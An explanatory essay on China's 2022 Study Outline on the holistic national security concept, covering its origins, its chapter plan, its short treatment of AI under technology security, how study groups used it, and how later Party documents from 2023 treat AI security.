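# China's 2022 study outline on the holistic national security concept and what it says about artificial intelligence

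## The security doctrine and the making of the textbook, 2014 to April 2022

The *Study Outline on the Holistic National Security Concept* (总体国家安全观学习纲要, hereafter the Study Outline) is a textbook of about 150 pages on the security doctrine of Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. The Party published it in April 2022 for cadres (干部), the officials and managers of the Party, the government and state institutions. The doctrine extends national security beyond defence to the economy, technology, culture, the environment and many other areas, and it puts the Party's hold on power first. Little of the book is directly about artificial intelligence, but cadres who deal with AI learn from it where technology fits among the Party's security concerns.

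Two Party bodies, the Central Propaganda Department and the Office of the Central National Security Commission, compiled the study outline. The department is in charge of ideology, publishing and political study. The office is the staff of the commission, which Xi chairs and which coordinates security work. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security* (2023), an American translation of one chapter with an introduction, dates the book to 14 April 2022. Mo (2022), in *CPC book lauds holistic view of national security*, reported for the state newspaper China Daily that distribution began on 15 April. That day was National Security Education Day and the eighth anniversary of Xi's launch of the doctrine.

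### Xi's speech of 2014 and the Commission

Xi presented the holistic national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the Commission's first meeting. Some translators use "comprehensive", "overall" or "total" instead of "holistic". He asked for a single security system covering eleven fields: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The Party has since added more fields.

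The fields fall under two headings, traditional and non-traditional security. In *The Edge of an Abyss*, an essay on the doctrine's origins, Blanchette (2022) describes traditional risks as threats to China's territory and threats from foreign armed forces. Non-traditional risks include pandemics, climate change, mass migration and challenges to Chinese culture, and they can start at home as easily as abroad. Sources differ on how to classify political threats. Chinese training material often lists political security as traditional, alongside military security, while the Center for Strategic Translation classes any threat that soldiers cannot deal with, including political subversion, as non-traditional.

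Xi also ranked the fields, with the people's security as the purpose of the whole, political security as its root and economic security as its foundation. Military, cultural and social security are guarantees, and international security is the outside support. The Study Outline uses "political security" to mean the security of the Party's ruling position and China's socialist system.

China had an official "new security concept" from around the turn of the century, which stressed mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and cooperation. Liu (2014), in *The Non-traditional Holistic National Security Concept*, argued that this concept dealt only with security abroad. Liu credited Xi with bringing domestic and foreign, traditional and non-traditional questions under one way of thinking.

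The Commission was meant to do the same for the bureaucracy. Xi explained its purpose in November 2013 at a full meeting, or plenum, of the Party's Central Committee. He said that China was under pressure from outside over its sovereignty and from inside over political and social stability, and that its existing security institutions could not keep up. A Chinese article from that time, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation as *Preparing China's National Security Strategy for the New Era*, lists the four duties he gave the new body: draw up and carry out a national security strategy, build the legal basis for security work, set policy, and study solutions to major problems.

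Blanchette traces the idea of such a body back to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Xi's predecessors had set up a coordinating group in 2000, but it lacked the political weight to overrule ministries. Some Chinese scholars wanted the new Commission to answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, and warned against the Party taking over the government's work. Xi made it a purely Party institution. It then dropped out of public view until its second known meeting in April 2018, around the time local commissions were spreading to the counties. In November 2021 the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of some two dozen people, approved a National Security Strategy for 2021–2025, which remains internal. The Study Outline followed five months later as an unclassified account of the doctrine behind the strategy.

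### The ten requirements and the plan of the book

In December 2020 Xi put the doctrine into a form that suited a textbook. He set out ten requirements while leading a Politburo study session on national security, one of the regular meetings where the leaders hear a lecture and Xi speaks. Chinese writers call the requirements the "ten persists" (十个坚持) because each begins with the verb for upholding or persisting in something. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen Yixin treats the ten as the core of the doctrine and the session as Xi's first complete statement of it. Chen is the minister of state security, so this is the authorised view.

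The compilers based the book on the ten requirements. The fullest description of how they did so is a 2022 article by Yuan Peng, who then headed the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. CSIS, a Washington research institute, has translated the article. Yuan counts nine chapters. The opening chapter is not based on the requirements, and the other eight rework them, combining the ninth and tenth requirements with the first.

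| Chapter | Subject | Yuan's label for it | Requirements of December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance of national security | Strategic position | None |
| 2 | Party leadership | Fundamental guarantee | 1. Absolute Party leadership; 9. Modernise the security system and its capabilities; 10. Strengthen the corps of security cadres |
| 3 | The Chinese path | Choice of path | 2. Keep to the Chinese path of national security |
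| 4 | The people's security | Fundamental standpoint | 3. Take the people's security as the purpose |
| 5 | Development and security | Inevitable requirement | 4. Coordinate development and security |
| 6 | Political security | Lifeline | 5. Put political security first |
| 7 | Security in each field | Main front and battlefield | 6. Advance security in all fields together |
| 8 | Risk prevention | Central task | 7. Give prominence to preventing and defusing risks |
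| 9 | International security | Responsibility of a major country | 8. Promote common international security |

The early chapters set out principles that apply to every field. They put security first among the Party's tasks because, according to the official argument, national revival depends on it. The second chapter, on who commands, includes institutional reform and the training of security staff. The outline thus treats both as matters of Party control, though another government might have treated them as administration.

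The third chapter is about the Chinese path, which Yuan describes by five features: the Party's leadership, the defence of territory, secure development, a "total war" approach to traditional and non-traditional threats together, and peaceful relations abroad. The fourth is about the people's security. In official writing, security work both protects citizens and relies on their help.

The fifth chapter, on coordinating development and security, is the most relevant to industry. This coordination has been a guiding principle of China's five-year plans since October 2020, and it affects any technology that could bring growth but carries risk. Yuan describes a "dynamic balance" between the two goals, but Blanchette thinks security now takes precedence, citing Xi's 2016 statement that it is the "top priority". On this reading, growth still matters as the basis of national power, but officials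 can no longer judge everything by it.

The second half of the book covers applications and begins with political security. Three Chinese scholars of the doctrine, Chen Xiangyang, Dong Chunling and Han Liqun, wrote in the Party journal Qiushi that the compilers deliberately put this chapter first, following Xi's own order. The Center for Strategic Translation, which cites them, adds that political security is the only field with its own chapter. That is correct if people's security and international security, which Xi's scheme treats as the purpose and the outside support, are not counted as fields. Military security, technology security and the other fields share chapter seven.

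The second-to-last chapter covers risk prevention, which rests on what Party writers call bottom-line thinking. This means planning for the worst case and dealing with a danger before it grows or spreads into another field. The last chapter presents China's security as compatible with that of other countries. Days after the book came out, Xi announced a Global Security Initiative on similar lines.

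Mo says the outline has eleven chapters but doesn't list them, while Yuan says it has nine. Yuan's count is more credible because he names the subject of each chapter and places political security sixth, which matches its number in the published translation. Mo's figure may include an introduction and a conclusion. The contents page of the earlier *Study Outline on Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era* (2019) lists an unnumbered opening part before chapter one, which is a precedent for the introduction but not the conclusion, and this explanation remains a guess.

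### What a study outline is

That earlier book set the pattern for study outlines (学习纲要), which are authorised summaries of Xi's ideas, or of one branch of them, for cadres to read in an organised way. The Central Propaganda Department compiled the 2019 volume, and the Party's Central Committee issued a notice approving it as "important auxiliary reading" for cadres and the public. It was auxiliary because Party members were to read Xi's original texts first and use the outline to help them grasp his ideas as a system. The Central Committee told Party committees at every level to put the outline into their study plans and to arrange training that left nobody out. The Central Committee (2023) approved a revised edition in much the same words.

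The security volume belongs to a series on particular subjects. Xinhua's *Study outline on Xi Jinping's economic thought published* (2022) records that a volume on the economy followed two months later, with 15 chapters and around 100,000 Chinese characters. The Propaganda Department produced it with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. For both volumes, the department worked with the body that runs the policy. The textbooks therefore carry some weight as evidence of official thinking, since the people responsible for each subject helped write them.

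The textbook is not law. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as a relative absence of danger to state power, sovereignty, the people's welfare and other vital interests, and the ability to maintain that condition. Separate Party regulations, which Chen mentions, set out who leads security work and who is accountable for it. The study outline creates no new offences, licences or ministerial powers. If it calls a technology risky, cadres are expected to watch that technology, but companies that sell it have no new rule to obey.

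Much of the reading takes place in study groups, where the leaders of a Party committee (理论学习中心组) or the members of a Party branch regularly read political texts together. A branch is the basic unit of the Party in a workplace. For example, a reading pack that China University of Mining and Technology (2022) compiled for its study groups and staff that May contains four texts, including a report of Xi's visit to another university and an article on putting the holistic national security concept into practice.

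### Official and outside readings of the doctrine

Yuan welcomed the Study Outline as "timely rain". He was not a neutral reviewer, because his institute housed the secretariat of a research centre founded in 2021, with the Propaganda Department's approval, to study and publicise the doctrine. He argued that competition between the great powers was intensifying, war had broken out in Ukraine, and traditional and non-traditional risks were making each other worse. In these conditions, he thought, a state that left each danger to a separate ministry would always respond too late. He also held that the people's security, political security and the national interest form a single whole. In foreign relations, he thought the doctrine offered a way out of the "security dilemma", in which each state's precautions alarm its neighbours, because in his view China seeks safety for others as well as for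 itself.

Other establishment writers explain the doctrine's origins and praise its results. Fu (2024), in *The Theoretical Construction, Practical Exploration and Global Significance of the Holistic National Security Concept*, traces it to Marxism, the Party's experience since 1949, classical Chinese statecraft and the rise and fall of great powers. Chen credits it with turning security work from scattered to centralised and from slow to efficient. Neither considers whether the doctrine might have made anything worse.

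Foreign analysts start from the doctrine's ranking of political security above other kinds. Blanchette argues that "CCP security" would be a more accurate name for it, and that putting it first in practice places the Party above the people whose safety is supposed to be the purpose. The Center for Strategic Translation reaches a similar view through history. Since Mao, Party leaders have feared "peaceful evolution", in which foreign powers slowly undo communist rule by encouraging dissent inside the country, and they saw in the Soviet collapse what it could look like. In the chapter on political security, the compilers warn of "hostile forces" who never rest, and direct cadres to guard the internet, the schools, and religious and ethnic minorities. The Center's editors call manuals of this kind a survival guide. However, their introduction accompanies only that chapter, which is entirely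 about threats to the Party, and a reader who began with the chapter on development would come away with a milder impression.

The meaning of political security is largely settled, since the compilers themselves define it as the Party's rule. The disagreement is about what happens when the Party's interest and the public's diverge. Yuan's formula of unity rules out such a conflict by definition. Blanchette treats the conflict as real and argues that the doctrine resolves it in the Party's favour. His reading is more convincing, because a county official short of time and money can follow the instruction to "put political security first" but gets no such guidance from "the people's security is the purpose".

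The breadth of the doctrine is harder to judge. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *Total National Security Paradigm* calls it a "maximalist conception of security" and says it has a bureaucratic use, because leaders in a Leninist system need a new theory before they can reorganise the state. Some of the gaps they wanted to close were real. Blanchette quotes a senior Party researcher, Tian Peiyan, who complained of weak rules for cross-border data flows, personal information and the management of cyberspace. Any government with a large digital economy has to face these problems, and a defence ministry could not have solved them.

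The same breadth encourages excess. Niangziguan, a town of 11,446 people southwest of Beijing, drew up a plan to prevent "colour revolutions", stop terrorists from hiding or raising money there, and resist infiltration by foreign Catholics. Blanchette thinks these threats are very unlikely in such a small town, and expects that cadres trained to see danger everywhere will lose sight of the risks that matter. Wang Yizhou of Peking University raised a similar worry at a conference on the doctrine on 13 April 2022, two days before the Study Outline went on sale. He said that an ever longer list of security concerns could overwhelm ministries and misguide national decisions.

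## What the 2022 text says about technology, AI and other new risks

AI appears in the Study Outline under technology security (科技安全), the third section of chapter seven. The section is a few pages long and mentions AI twice, once as a field in which China should lead and once as one that needs new laws. Emily Jin translated the section for the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), which includes the Chinese original.

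The 2022 outline does not define technology security. Lanzhou University's *Study Reference* (2025), a reading pack for the university's Party study groups, defines it as covering a country's scientists, equipment, research and results, the safe application of those results, and the support that technology gives to other fields of security. The term therefore covers two different worries, that a country may lack a technology it needs and that a technology it has may do harm. Most of the outline's section on technology security is about the lack of technology. The warnings about harm fill three short paragraphs near the end, roughly a tenth of the text.

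### Self-reliance and choke points

The study outline begins with history, giving technological backwardness as one root of China's defeats in modern times. It says that technological strength decides the balance of power between states. It also says that China now keeps pace with other countries or leads them in some frontier fields, but acknowledges weaknesses in original research and in how the state organises science. The English version overstates this self-criticism. The Chinese text describes the country's capacity for original innovation as "still not strong", which Jin translates as a "very weak starting point".

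The study outline proposes home-grown innovation as the remedy. It argues that a country that only imitates others will stay at the bottom of the industrial value chain. It calls for new national laboratories, less duplicated funding and more scientists trained in China, because it says a country of China's size cannot import all the talent it needs. It also says that the more other countries try to block China, the more China should join international research networks and recruit from abroad.

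The next part covers key core technologies (关键核心技术). The Center for Strategic Translation defines these as technologies that give a strategic advantage to whoever controls them, and adds that Chinese leaders mostly use the phrase for things China cannot yet make without foreign help. The idea predates Xi's leadership. In 2006 the State Council declared that "real core technologies cannot be bought", but planners then still expected Chinese firms to learn by taking part in the world economy. That confidence faded during the 2010s, and American export controls later seemed to confirm the doubts.

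By 2022 the compilers were writing of a battle that China must win. They call for a "new whole-of-nation system", in which the state organises major research projects while the market still plays the decisive part in allocating resources. They do not explain who decides when state plans and market forces conflict. The most urgent targets are "choke points" (卡脖子, literally "seizing the neck"), where a foreign supplier could cut China off. The compilers attribute these to weak basic research and call for more funding for it. They also want legal checks on transferring intellectual property abroad when it affects national security.

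Chapter five, on development and security, contains the economic side of this argument. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* quotes the compilers' description of supply-chain choke points as the "Achilles' heel" of China's economy. Its editors suspect that some of the chapter's security arguments merely justify policies that the Party had adopted for other reasons. They find the arguments for self-reliance less forced, and the same judgement fits the technology section, because foreign governments can in fact withhold chips and software.

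### AI as a field to lead in

The final part of the section is about seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of science. The outline attributes the West's modern dominance largely to its command of advanced technology and tells officials to judge early where the next breakthroughs will come. It first mentions AI here, at the top of a list of frontier fields in which the state should start "strategic and reserve" research projects, meaning work that may produce results only much later.

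The section contains three lists of technologies, each with a different instruction.

| Part of the section | Fields | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Choke points | Oil and gas, basic raw materials, high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds, scientific instruments, chemical preparations | Gain independent control of the key technologies |
| Commanding heights | AI, quantum information, integrated circuits, advanced manufacturing, life and health sciences, brain science, biological breeding, aerospace, deep earth and deep sea | Start research projects early |
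| Risks of technology | AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving, drones, service robots | Speed up legislation |

The outline's choke points include the high-end chips that AI runs on, but not AI itself. The outline seems to treat AI as a race that China could win if it secured the hardware. Its list of frontier fields is nearly the same as one Xi used in a speech to China's leading scientists in May 2021, so the order of the list reflects established policy more than any new judgement.

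Although the passage is brief, the leadership had been paying attention to AI for years. The Politburo held a study session on it in 2018, more than a year after the government issued a national AI development plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, covers that session, where Xi called for AI's "healthy development". Cadres could read about the Party's plans for AI in other documents, so the Study Outline needed only a few lines to describe AI's place in the security doctrine.

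Government spending suggests how officials balance the pursuit of leadership against the removal of choke points. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, economists who studied the state's lists of research projects found the money concentrated in sectors where Chinese firms already had an advantage or could soon gain one. This favours fields where China might overtake its rivals over those where it is furthest behind. The targets are many years away, though, and the Center's editors think it is too early to judge the results.

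### The sentence on legislation and its translation

The outline mentions AI for the second time after it turns to the dangers of technology. In close translation, the passage reads: speed up the building of an early-warning and monitoring system for technology security, and speed up legislation concerning AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving, drones, service robots and similar fields.

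In the Chinese text, the six listed fields are the subjects of the legislation. The word 围绕 ("around" or "concerning") introduces them, and the verb that follows is "speed up", with legislative work as its object. The adjective 相关 ("relevant"), placed before "legislative work", also refers to the list. Jin ends her first sentence after mentioning the monitoring system. Her next sentence begins "Efforts should focus on fields such as artificial intelligence" and adds legislation at the end as a further task.

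In the Chinese text, the monitoring system is for technology security in general, which might mean watching for a foreign embargo as much as for a dangerous product. The text does not exclude AI from this system, but it explicitly calls only for laws on AI. A reader of the English version could draw the broader conclusion that the Party planned to watch AI for signs of danger, perhaps through something like an incident-reporting system.

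The study outline takes the sentence word for word from a speech that Xi gave to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School on 21 January 2019. The wording matches the official Chinese summary in CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. The English version there also separates the list from the legislation, so two people reading English translations independently could make the same mistake.

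The speech was about bottom-line thinking and covered risks in politics, ideology, the economy, technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. Xu (2019), in *Readiness to manage risks called key task*, reported it for China Daily the next day. AI was a small item in a long speech that also gave officials extensive economic instructions, such as to steady employment, finance, foreign trade and investment.

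Xi's 2019 paragraph on technology is almost entirely about how research is organised. He wanted national laboratories, less duplication and better coordination between universities and industry, and he mentioned early warning and legislation only in the last sentence. The 2022 outline moves his complaints about duplicated and scattered research to the part on self-reliance, and puts the sentence on legislation among paragraphs about ethics and misuse, where it reads more like a warning about AI than it did in the original.

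The sentence was already three years old in 2022, so it is limited evidence of official thinking that year. Its reuse does show that the Party still considered the task unfinished. The Lanzhou pack, from April 2025, repeats the sentence in its answer to a question about the main tasks of technology security, but cuts the list to AI, gene editing and medical diagnostics.

### What the compilers count as a technological risk

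The study outline describes technology as a "double-edged sword" that can benefit the public but that some people can use to damage the public interest. The danger here comes from people with bad intentions. The outline gives no examples, but a drone attack or software used for fraud would fit. It also says officials must watch for risks that spread as companies introduce new technologies and services.

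The study outline combines formal rules with self-restraint to deal with such risks. It says that ethical requirements should apply throughout research and development and in every field of science, and that regulators should respond quickly enough to keep the risks of research "controllable" (可控). It calls on officials to promote innovation and prevent harm at the same time. But it names no regulator and doesn't say how much risk to accept, when a project should stop, or how to decide cases in which safety would slow innovation.

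Directly after calling for legislation, the outline says officials should balance fairness with efficiency, capital with labour, and technology with employment, so that more people share in the gains. This passage does not mention automation, but the sentence before it mentions self-driving and service robots. Chapter five also suggests a political motive. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, it treats measures against inequality as protection against polarisation and populism. On that view, a driver who loses his job to a self-driving lorry needs help but is also a possible source of unrest.

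Just before these paragraphs, the outline discusses a different danger, surprise attack. To prevent an enemy from using superior technology to catch China unprepared, the compilers want China to develop its own "assassin's maces" (杀手锏), weapons or techniques with which a weaker side can overcome a stronger one. They quote Xi's advice to follow an "asymmetric" strategy, which means investing where China has particular strengths instead of matching its rivals everywhere.

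This is in tension with the advice on ethics and regulation. If the main danger is that a rival develops a technology first, officials have reason to speed up, but preventing misuse or social disruption may require them to slow some projects down until the rules are ready. The outline recommends both and does not consider whether rushing might make a technology less safe. It gives more space to moving quickly, so an ambitious official would probably remember that advice better.

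The section does not mention AI escaping human control. The word "controllable" appears in it three times, and a reader of a translation might take it for a reference to that problem. Two of the uses are in the phrase 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"), applied once to the supply of talent and once to key core technologies, where it means that China rather than a foreign supplier has control. The third is in the line about keeping the risks of research controllable. An official could apply that line to an AI system that its operators can no longer control, but it applies equally well to an accident in a genetics laboratory. Nothing in the passage shows that it was written with runaway AI in mind.

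This finding applies only to the technology section. The Study Outline is a printed book, and no complete text seems to be openly available online, so the rest of the book could contain a further passage on AI. Chapter eight, on preventing and defusing risks, would be the most natural place for one.

### Other emerging domains

Party writers use the term "emerging domains" (新兴领域) for newer areas of security such as cyberspace, data, biology, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and AI. Several of these appear in the technology section, mostly as opportunities. The section lists aerospace, the deep sea, brain science and biological breeding among the frontier fields for early research. It mentions cyberspace only in the goal of making China a strong internet power, and it does not mention the polar regions. The exceptions are gene editing and drones, which the outline lists as fields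 that need laws.

Other sections of chapter seven may treat some of these domains as dangers. For example, a section on military security could discuss autonomous weapons. The technology section alone is not enough to tell, because a text on scientific progress would naturally present space and the deep sea as places to explore.

The Center for Strategic Translation's introductions to chapters five and six do not mention AI. The introduction to chapter five deals with supply chains, foreign pressure and economic growth. The introduction to chapter six, on political security, reports that the compilers blame hostile forces for planning the mass protests that follow outrage online. It focuses on the people who stir up the outrage and does not discuss the algorithms that decide which posts people see, although they would be an obvious topic here. However, the Center's editors chose quotations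 to explain each chapter's main argument, and could easily have passed over a brief reference to AI.

### From 11 security fields to 20

The technology section lists AI as one item among several. AI probably doesn't have its own section elsewhere in chapter seven, judging by the official lists of security fields from the same period.

Xi's 2014 list had eleven security fields, including technology but not AI. The Chinese original, reproduced in the Lanzhou pack, ends with 等 ("and so on"), which left room for more. The Center for Strategic Translation's English quotation of the speech lists only ten because it omits homeland security. In 2019 the Central Committee raised the rank of technology security by adding it to the fields that Xi had called guarantees.

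MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, counted 16 fields of national security in 2022. The newer ones were overseas interests, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. By 2024, Chinese lists had 20 fields, having added finance, food, data and AI. AI therefore became a separate field only after the Study Outline came out. These totals are approximate because writers differ on which fields to include. For example, the Center for Strategic Translation already described food security as an addition in January 2023.

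When AI was part of technology security, the main concern was dependence on foreign technology, so a cadre could reasonably think that AI was secure once China could build it alone. Treating AI security as a separate field allows for the possibility that a Chinese-made system is itself dangerous. According to the Lanzhou pack, in February 2025 Xi named "AI security" (人工智能安全) alongside disaster relief, workplace safety and the safety of food and medicines. These all concern everyday dangers that local officials have to prevent, whoever made the product.

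## How officials were taught from the book

The Central Propaganda Department and the Office of the Central National Security Commission, which compiled the Study Outline, also sent out a joint notice telling Party committees at every level to put the book into their study plans. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security and the deputy director who ran the Commission's office from day to day, described the notice in the Party journal Qiushi in April 2022. China University of Mining and Technology reprinted his article in the May reading pack for its study groups.

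Committees had to study the book promptly and systematically, think it through and relate it to their own work. Chen Wenqing wanted them to concentrate on the "key few" (关键少数), meaning leading officials, and to reach the general public through publicity. He called the book "authoritative auxiliary reading", and People's Daily Online used almost the same label on 16 April. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Party committees at all administrative levels received the book. Neither source gives a print run, so it is unclear how many copies each committee got or whether ordinary Party branches got any.

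The Party was setting up local security offices at the time, and Chen Wenqing told committees to staff them fully. The Center's editors describe the book as an accessible overview for the millions of cadres who now had to carry out the doctrine. For someone newly posted to a county security office, reading a short textbook may have been a useful introduction to the job as well as a political duty.

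Other study texts had higher-ranking sponsors than the security outline. The Central Committee issued the notice for the 2023 edition of the general outline of Xi's thought. In July 2022 the Central Committee's General Office circulated an order to study the fourth volume of *The Governance of China*, Xi's collected speeches and writings. Only its own compilers issued a notice for the security outline, at least in Chen Wenqing's account. A Party secretary with little time for study would probably have taken the texts with higher-ranking sponsors first.

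### The official interpreters

Chen Wenqing's article was the most authoritative guide to the book because his office had helped write the book. He told readers that security was not the job of any single department, which implied that officials in charge of industry or science could not leave it to the police. He also said that officials should give security the same weight as development and decide on both at the same time.

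He mentioned AI twice. The first time, he said China had become better able to protect itself in AI, data, biology, outer space and other new fields, but he gave no examples of this improvement. The second time, he included AI in a list of 20 fields that the doctrine covers, with technology as a separate item. He added that the list would change as society developed.

Chen Wenqing, a senior security official, was already listing AI as a separate field in the month the Study Outline was published, although the MERICS counts suggest it became one only afterwards. His list also makes it harder to rule out a separate passage on AI in chapter seven. However, when he described what the book covers, he named seven fields, including technology but not AI.

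Yuan Peng's article, which CSIS translated, mentions neither AI nor technology security. Yuan highlighted the book's language of struggle, citing its lines on winning the ideological struggle and the "people's war" against COVID-19. He argued that struggle is the essential feature of security work. He also hoped the book would help national security studies grow as a "primary-level discipline", which ranks just below the broad categories in China's official classification of academic subjects.

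The research centre on the doctrine, which opened at Yuan's institute on 14 April 2021, was already working to expand national security as an academic subject. Its declared roles were to develop theory, spread propaganda and train specialists. In the centre's first year, the institute gained the right to train doctoral students in national security and founded a bimonthly journal, *National Security Research*. Yuan then promised that the centre would take responsibility for studying and publicising the Study Outline.

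The third explanation is a Qiushi article by Chen Xiangyang, Dong Chunling and Han Liqun, published on 22 August 2022. Its title is a call to study, publicise and implement the book. The Center for Strategic Translation cites the article only for the order of the book's chapters, so it is unclear from that citation whether the article discusses AI.

### What study groups read

The pack from China University of Mining and Technology shows how the book reached one group of readers. The university's propaganda department compiled it in April 2022 for study groups in faculties and other units, for Party branches and for staff, and marked it for internal reading. Chen Wenqing's article takes up eight of its 23 pages, and an article on preventing risks takes up nine.

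The pack included no excerpts from the Study Outline. Its readers learned that the book existed, why it mattered and that they had to study it. Some may also have had a copy.

The same pack's passage on technology security comes from the article on risks, a 2020 introduction to a collection of 404 excerpts from Xi's speeches and writings. The passage says that China cannot get key core technologies by buying or begging for them, calls dependence on foreign internet technology the country's greatest hidden danger, and demands a breakthrough in chips. It does not mention AI. A lecturer who read the whole pack would have come across AI only in Chen Wenqing's two lists, and would have learned about technology mainly as something that foreigners could withhold.

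Elsewhere, groups studied the doctrine from other texts. Hebei University of Technology's *Reference Materials for Political Theory Study* (2022), a pack for April of that year, assigns chapter 14 of the *Study Outline on Xi Jinping Thought* in its section for National Security Education Day. That book is the general textbook of 2019, which is easy to confuse with the new one because their titles are similar. The news reports in the pack stop at 1 April, so it was probably finished before the new book was on sale.

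That excuse does not apply to Chongqing Technology and Business University's *Study Materials for Organisational Life* (2022), a pack for the regular meetings of Party members. It is dated 30 April, two weeks after the launch, but the Study Outline is not among its 16 items. The pack does include Xi's May 2021 speech to China's leading scientists, which lists nearly the same frontier technologies as the Study Outline. Its readers could therefore find AI near the top of a list of national priorities without reading the Study Outline.

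A Sichuan University college of water engineering also left the Study Outline off its study list for May. The eight items in its *Party Branch Study Reference* (2022) for that month include a text by Xi on scientific self-reliance. In September, Beijing Institute of Technology set seven required readings, which included the order to study *The Governance of China* but not the Study Outline.

The Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) taught the doctrine through a sheet of 55 questions and answers, filed on its website under April 2022. The sheet covers political, homeland, military and economic security. It has no question on technology security or AI, although its readers worked at a physics laboratory, and it does not mention the Study Outline. It warns cadres against "political numbness", the failure to notice an enemy or tell right from wrong.

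None of these packs assigned the book's section on technology security. The sample is small and skewed toward universities and research institutes, which often post such material online. It includes no ministry, city or county government, where cadres decide which AI projects to fund or permit. A ministry of industry might well have spent a session on the technology section without publishing its reading list.

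The national training system also taught from the fourth volume of *The Governance of China*. In August 2022 the Guangdong Organisation Department, which manages the province's cadres, passed on an order from Beijing to take online courses on it. The 22 courses covered the volume as a whole and each of its 21 topics. The volume includes a speech by Xi on national security, so cadres could study the doctrine in his own words, which the Party wants them to read before any outline.

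By 2024, study materials had turned to newer texts. For National Security Education Day that year, Hebei University of Technology's *Reference Materials for Political Theory Study* (2024) taught the doctrine through three articles. Two of them were about a "new security pattern" (新安全格局), a phrase from Xi's report to the Party congress of October 2022. The Study Outline came out before that congress, so it could not explain what he said there. In October 2024, Soochow University's *Study Group Reference Materials* (2024) gave the university's leaders recent quotations from Xi and a ten-page publicity handbook on the doctrine, also from 2024.

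The Ministry of Education's Department of Ideological and Political Work (2024) ordered schools and universities to mark the doctrine's tenth anniversary with online classes, a quiz and a competition for student work. It listed eight security laws as teaching material but did not name the Study Outline. Lanzhou University's April 2025 pack consists of quotations from Xi followed by questions and answers, and its contents page does not list the book either. This is the latest pack in the group, so the reading for 2026 is unknown.

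The book seems to have been assigned reading for only a short time. The sentence on AI legislation in the Lanzhou pack does not prove that the book influenced the pack, since the compilers could have taken it directly from Xi's 2019 speech.

### Whether political study changes conduct

A reading pack is evidence that someone assigned a text, but not that officials read it, believed it or acted differently afterwards. People who study the Party disagree about how much that matters.

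One argument for taking the texts seriously is that they teach officials which words to use. Chen Yixin's 2024 formula, that security work had gone from scattered to centralised and from slow to efficient, had appeared in Chen Wenqing's article two years earlier. An article on security in Xinjiang, also translated by CSIS, mentions the Study Outline's publication and calls the doctrine a "new height" in the Party's understanding of security. Chen Wenqing had already used that phrase, as had the CAS question sheet. The book collected this existing vocabulary in one place and presented it to cadres as correct.

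Shared vocabulary can affect decisions even if nobody is persuaded by the doctrine. An official who wants money for a computing centre can describe it as a way to remove a choke point, and superiors who have read the same texts will recognise the claim. Another who wants to delay a project can cite the need to balance development with security. Party secretaries also have a practical reason to know what counts as a security failure, because they might have to answer for one. Chen Wenqing tied the study campaign to Party regulations of 2018 and 2021 that make committees responsible for national security in their areas.

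Sceptics reply that much political study is a formality, and parts of the packs support this view. The Chongqing pack runs to at least 167 pages, a lot to read for one month's meetings. Several of the CAS questions require only a date, such as when the National Security Law took effect. The Ministry of Education wanted reports on National Security Education Day by 17 April, two days later, which gave universities time to count the students who took part but hardly enough to find out what they had learned. The Guangdong order did call for local departments to pass on participants' opinions, but people taking a compulsory course on the leader's speeches are unlikely to criticise it.

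On a visit to Hunan in March 2024, Xi himself told officials to stamp out formalism, the Party's word for going through the motions, and to reduce the burden on lower-level staff. He was speaking about administration in general, not about study sessions. Hebei University of Technology then reprinted his remarks in its next study pack for staff.

These two views are compatible, because officials can learn a text well enough to repeat it without changing how they judge a problem. The security plan of Niangziguan, the small town in Blanchette's essay, shows how easily local officials can copy national priorities into a document whether or not those priorities fit the area, though it is not evidence about the Study Outline in particular. Political study therefore probably affects what officials write more than how they weigh an unfamiliar risk.

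Most cadres in 2022 were unfamiliar with AI as a risk, and their reading packs had much more about chips, self-reliance and foreign pressure than about how an AI system might go wrong.

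## How later security documents treat AI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after the Study Outline came out. Six months later, the Central National Security Commission named AI security as one of its tasks, and by 2025 Xi had called for a warning and emergency system for AI.

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which makes these statements hard to interpret. An official who writes about 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) may be worried about an AI system that malfunctions, one that depends on foreign chips, or one that spreads banned opinions, and usually only the surrounding text shows which.

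### The 2023 textbook and the Commission's meeting

In April 2023 the Central Committee approved an edition of the Central Propaganda Department's general textbook on Xi's thought. Its ten-page chapter on national security does not mention AI. The chapter lists 16 security fields, ending with biology, although Chen Wenqing had included AI in his list a year earlier. It has separate paragraphs on cyber, biological and public health security, among others, but none on technology security. Calls for home-grown technology appear in the paragraphs on economic, cyber and biological security. Cadres would have learned less about AI as a risk from this chapter than from the Study Outline.

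AI does appear in other chapters, as a new engine of economic growth and a source of new art forms. The edition also calls on news organisations to explore using AI to gather, produce and distribute news so that they can guide public opinion better, which makes AI a tool for political security. The edition came out only five months after ChatGPT, and its main purpose was to add the ideas of the October 2022 Party congress, so it may omit AI risk simply because of when it was compiled.

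The leadership moved faster than the textbook. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, meeting on the economy, told officials to take the development of artificial general intelligence seriously and guard against its risks. On 30 May the Commission held its first meeting of the new five-year term. Xinhua's Chinese report gives five tasks in this order:

1. safeguard political security;
2. improve the security governance of networks, data and AI;
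3. speed up a system for monitoring national security risks and giving early warning;
4. strengthen the legal basis of security work;
5. strengthen security education.

The second task was a new duty for officials, since the Study Outline had called only for AI legislation. The third covers national security risks of every kind, and the report does not link it specifically to AI. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), combines networks and data as "internet data" and omits the legal task.

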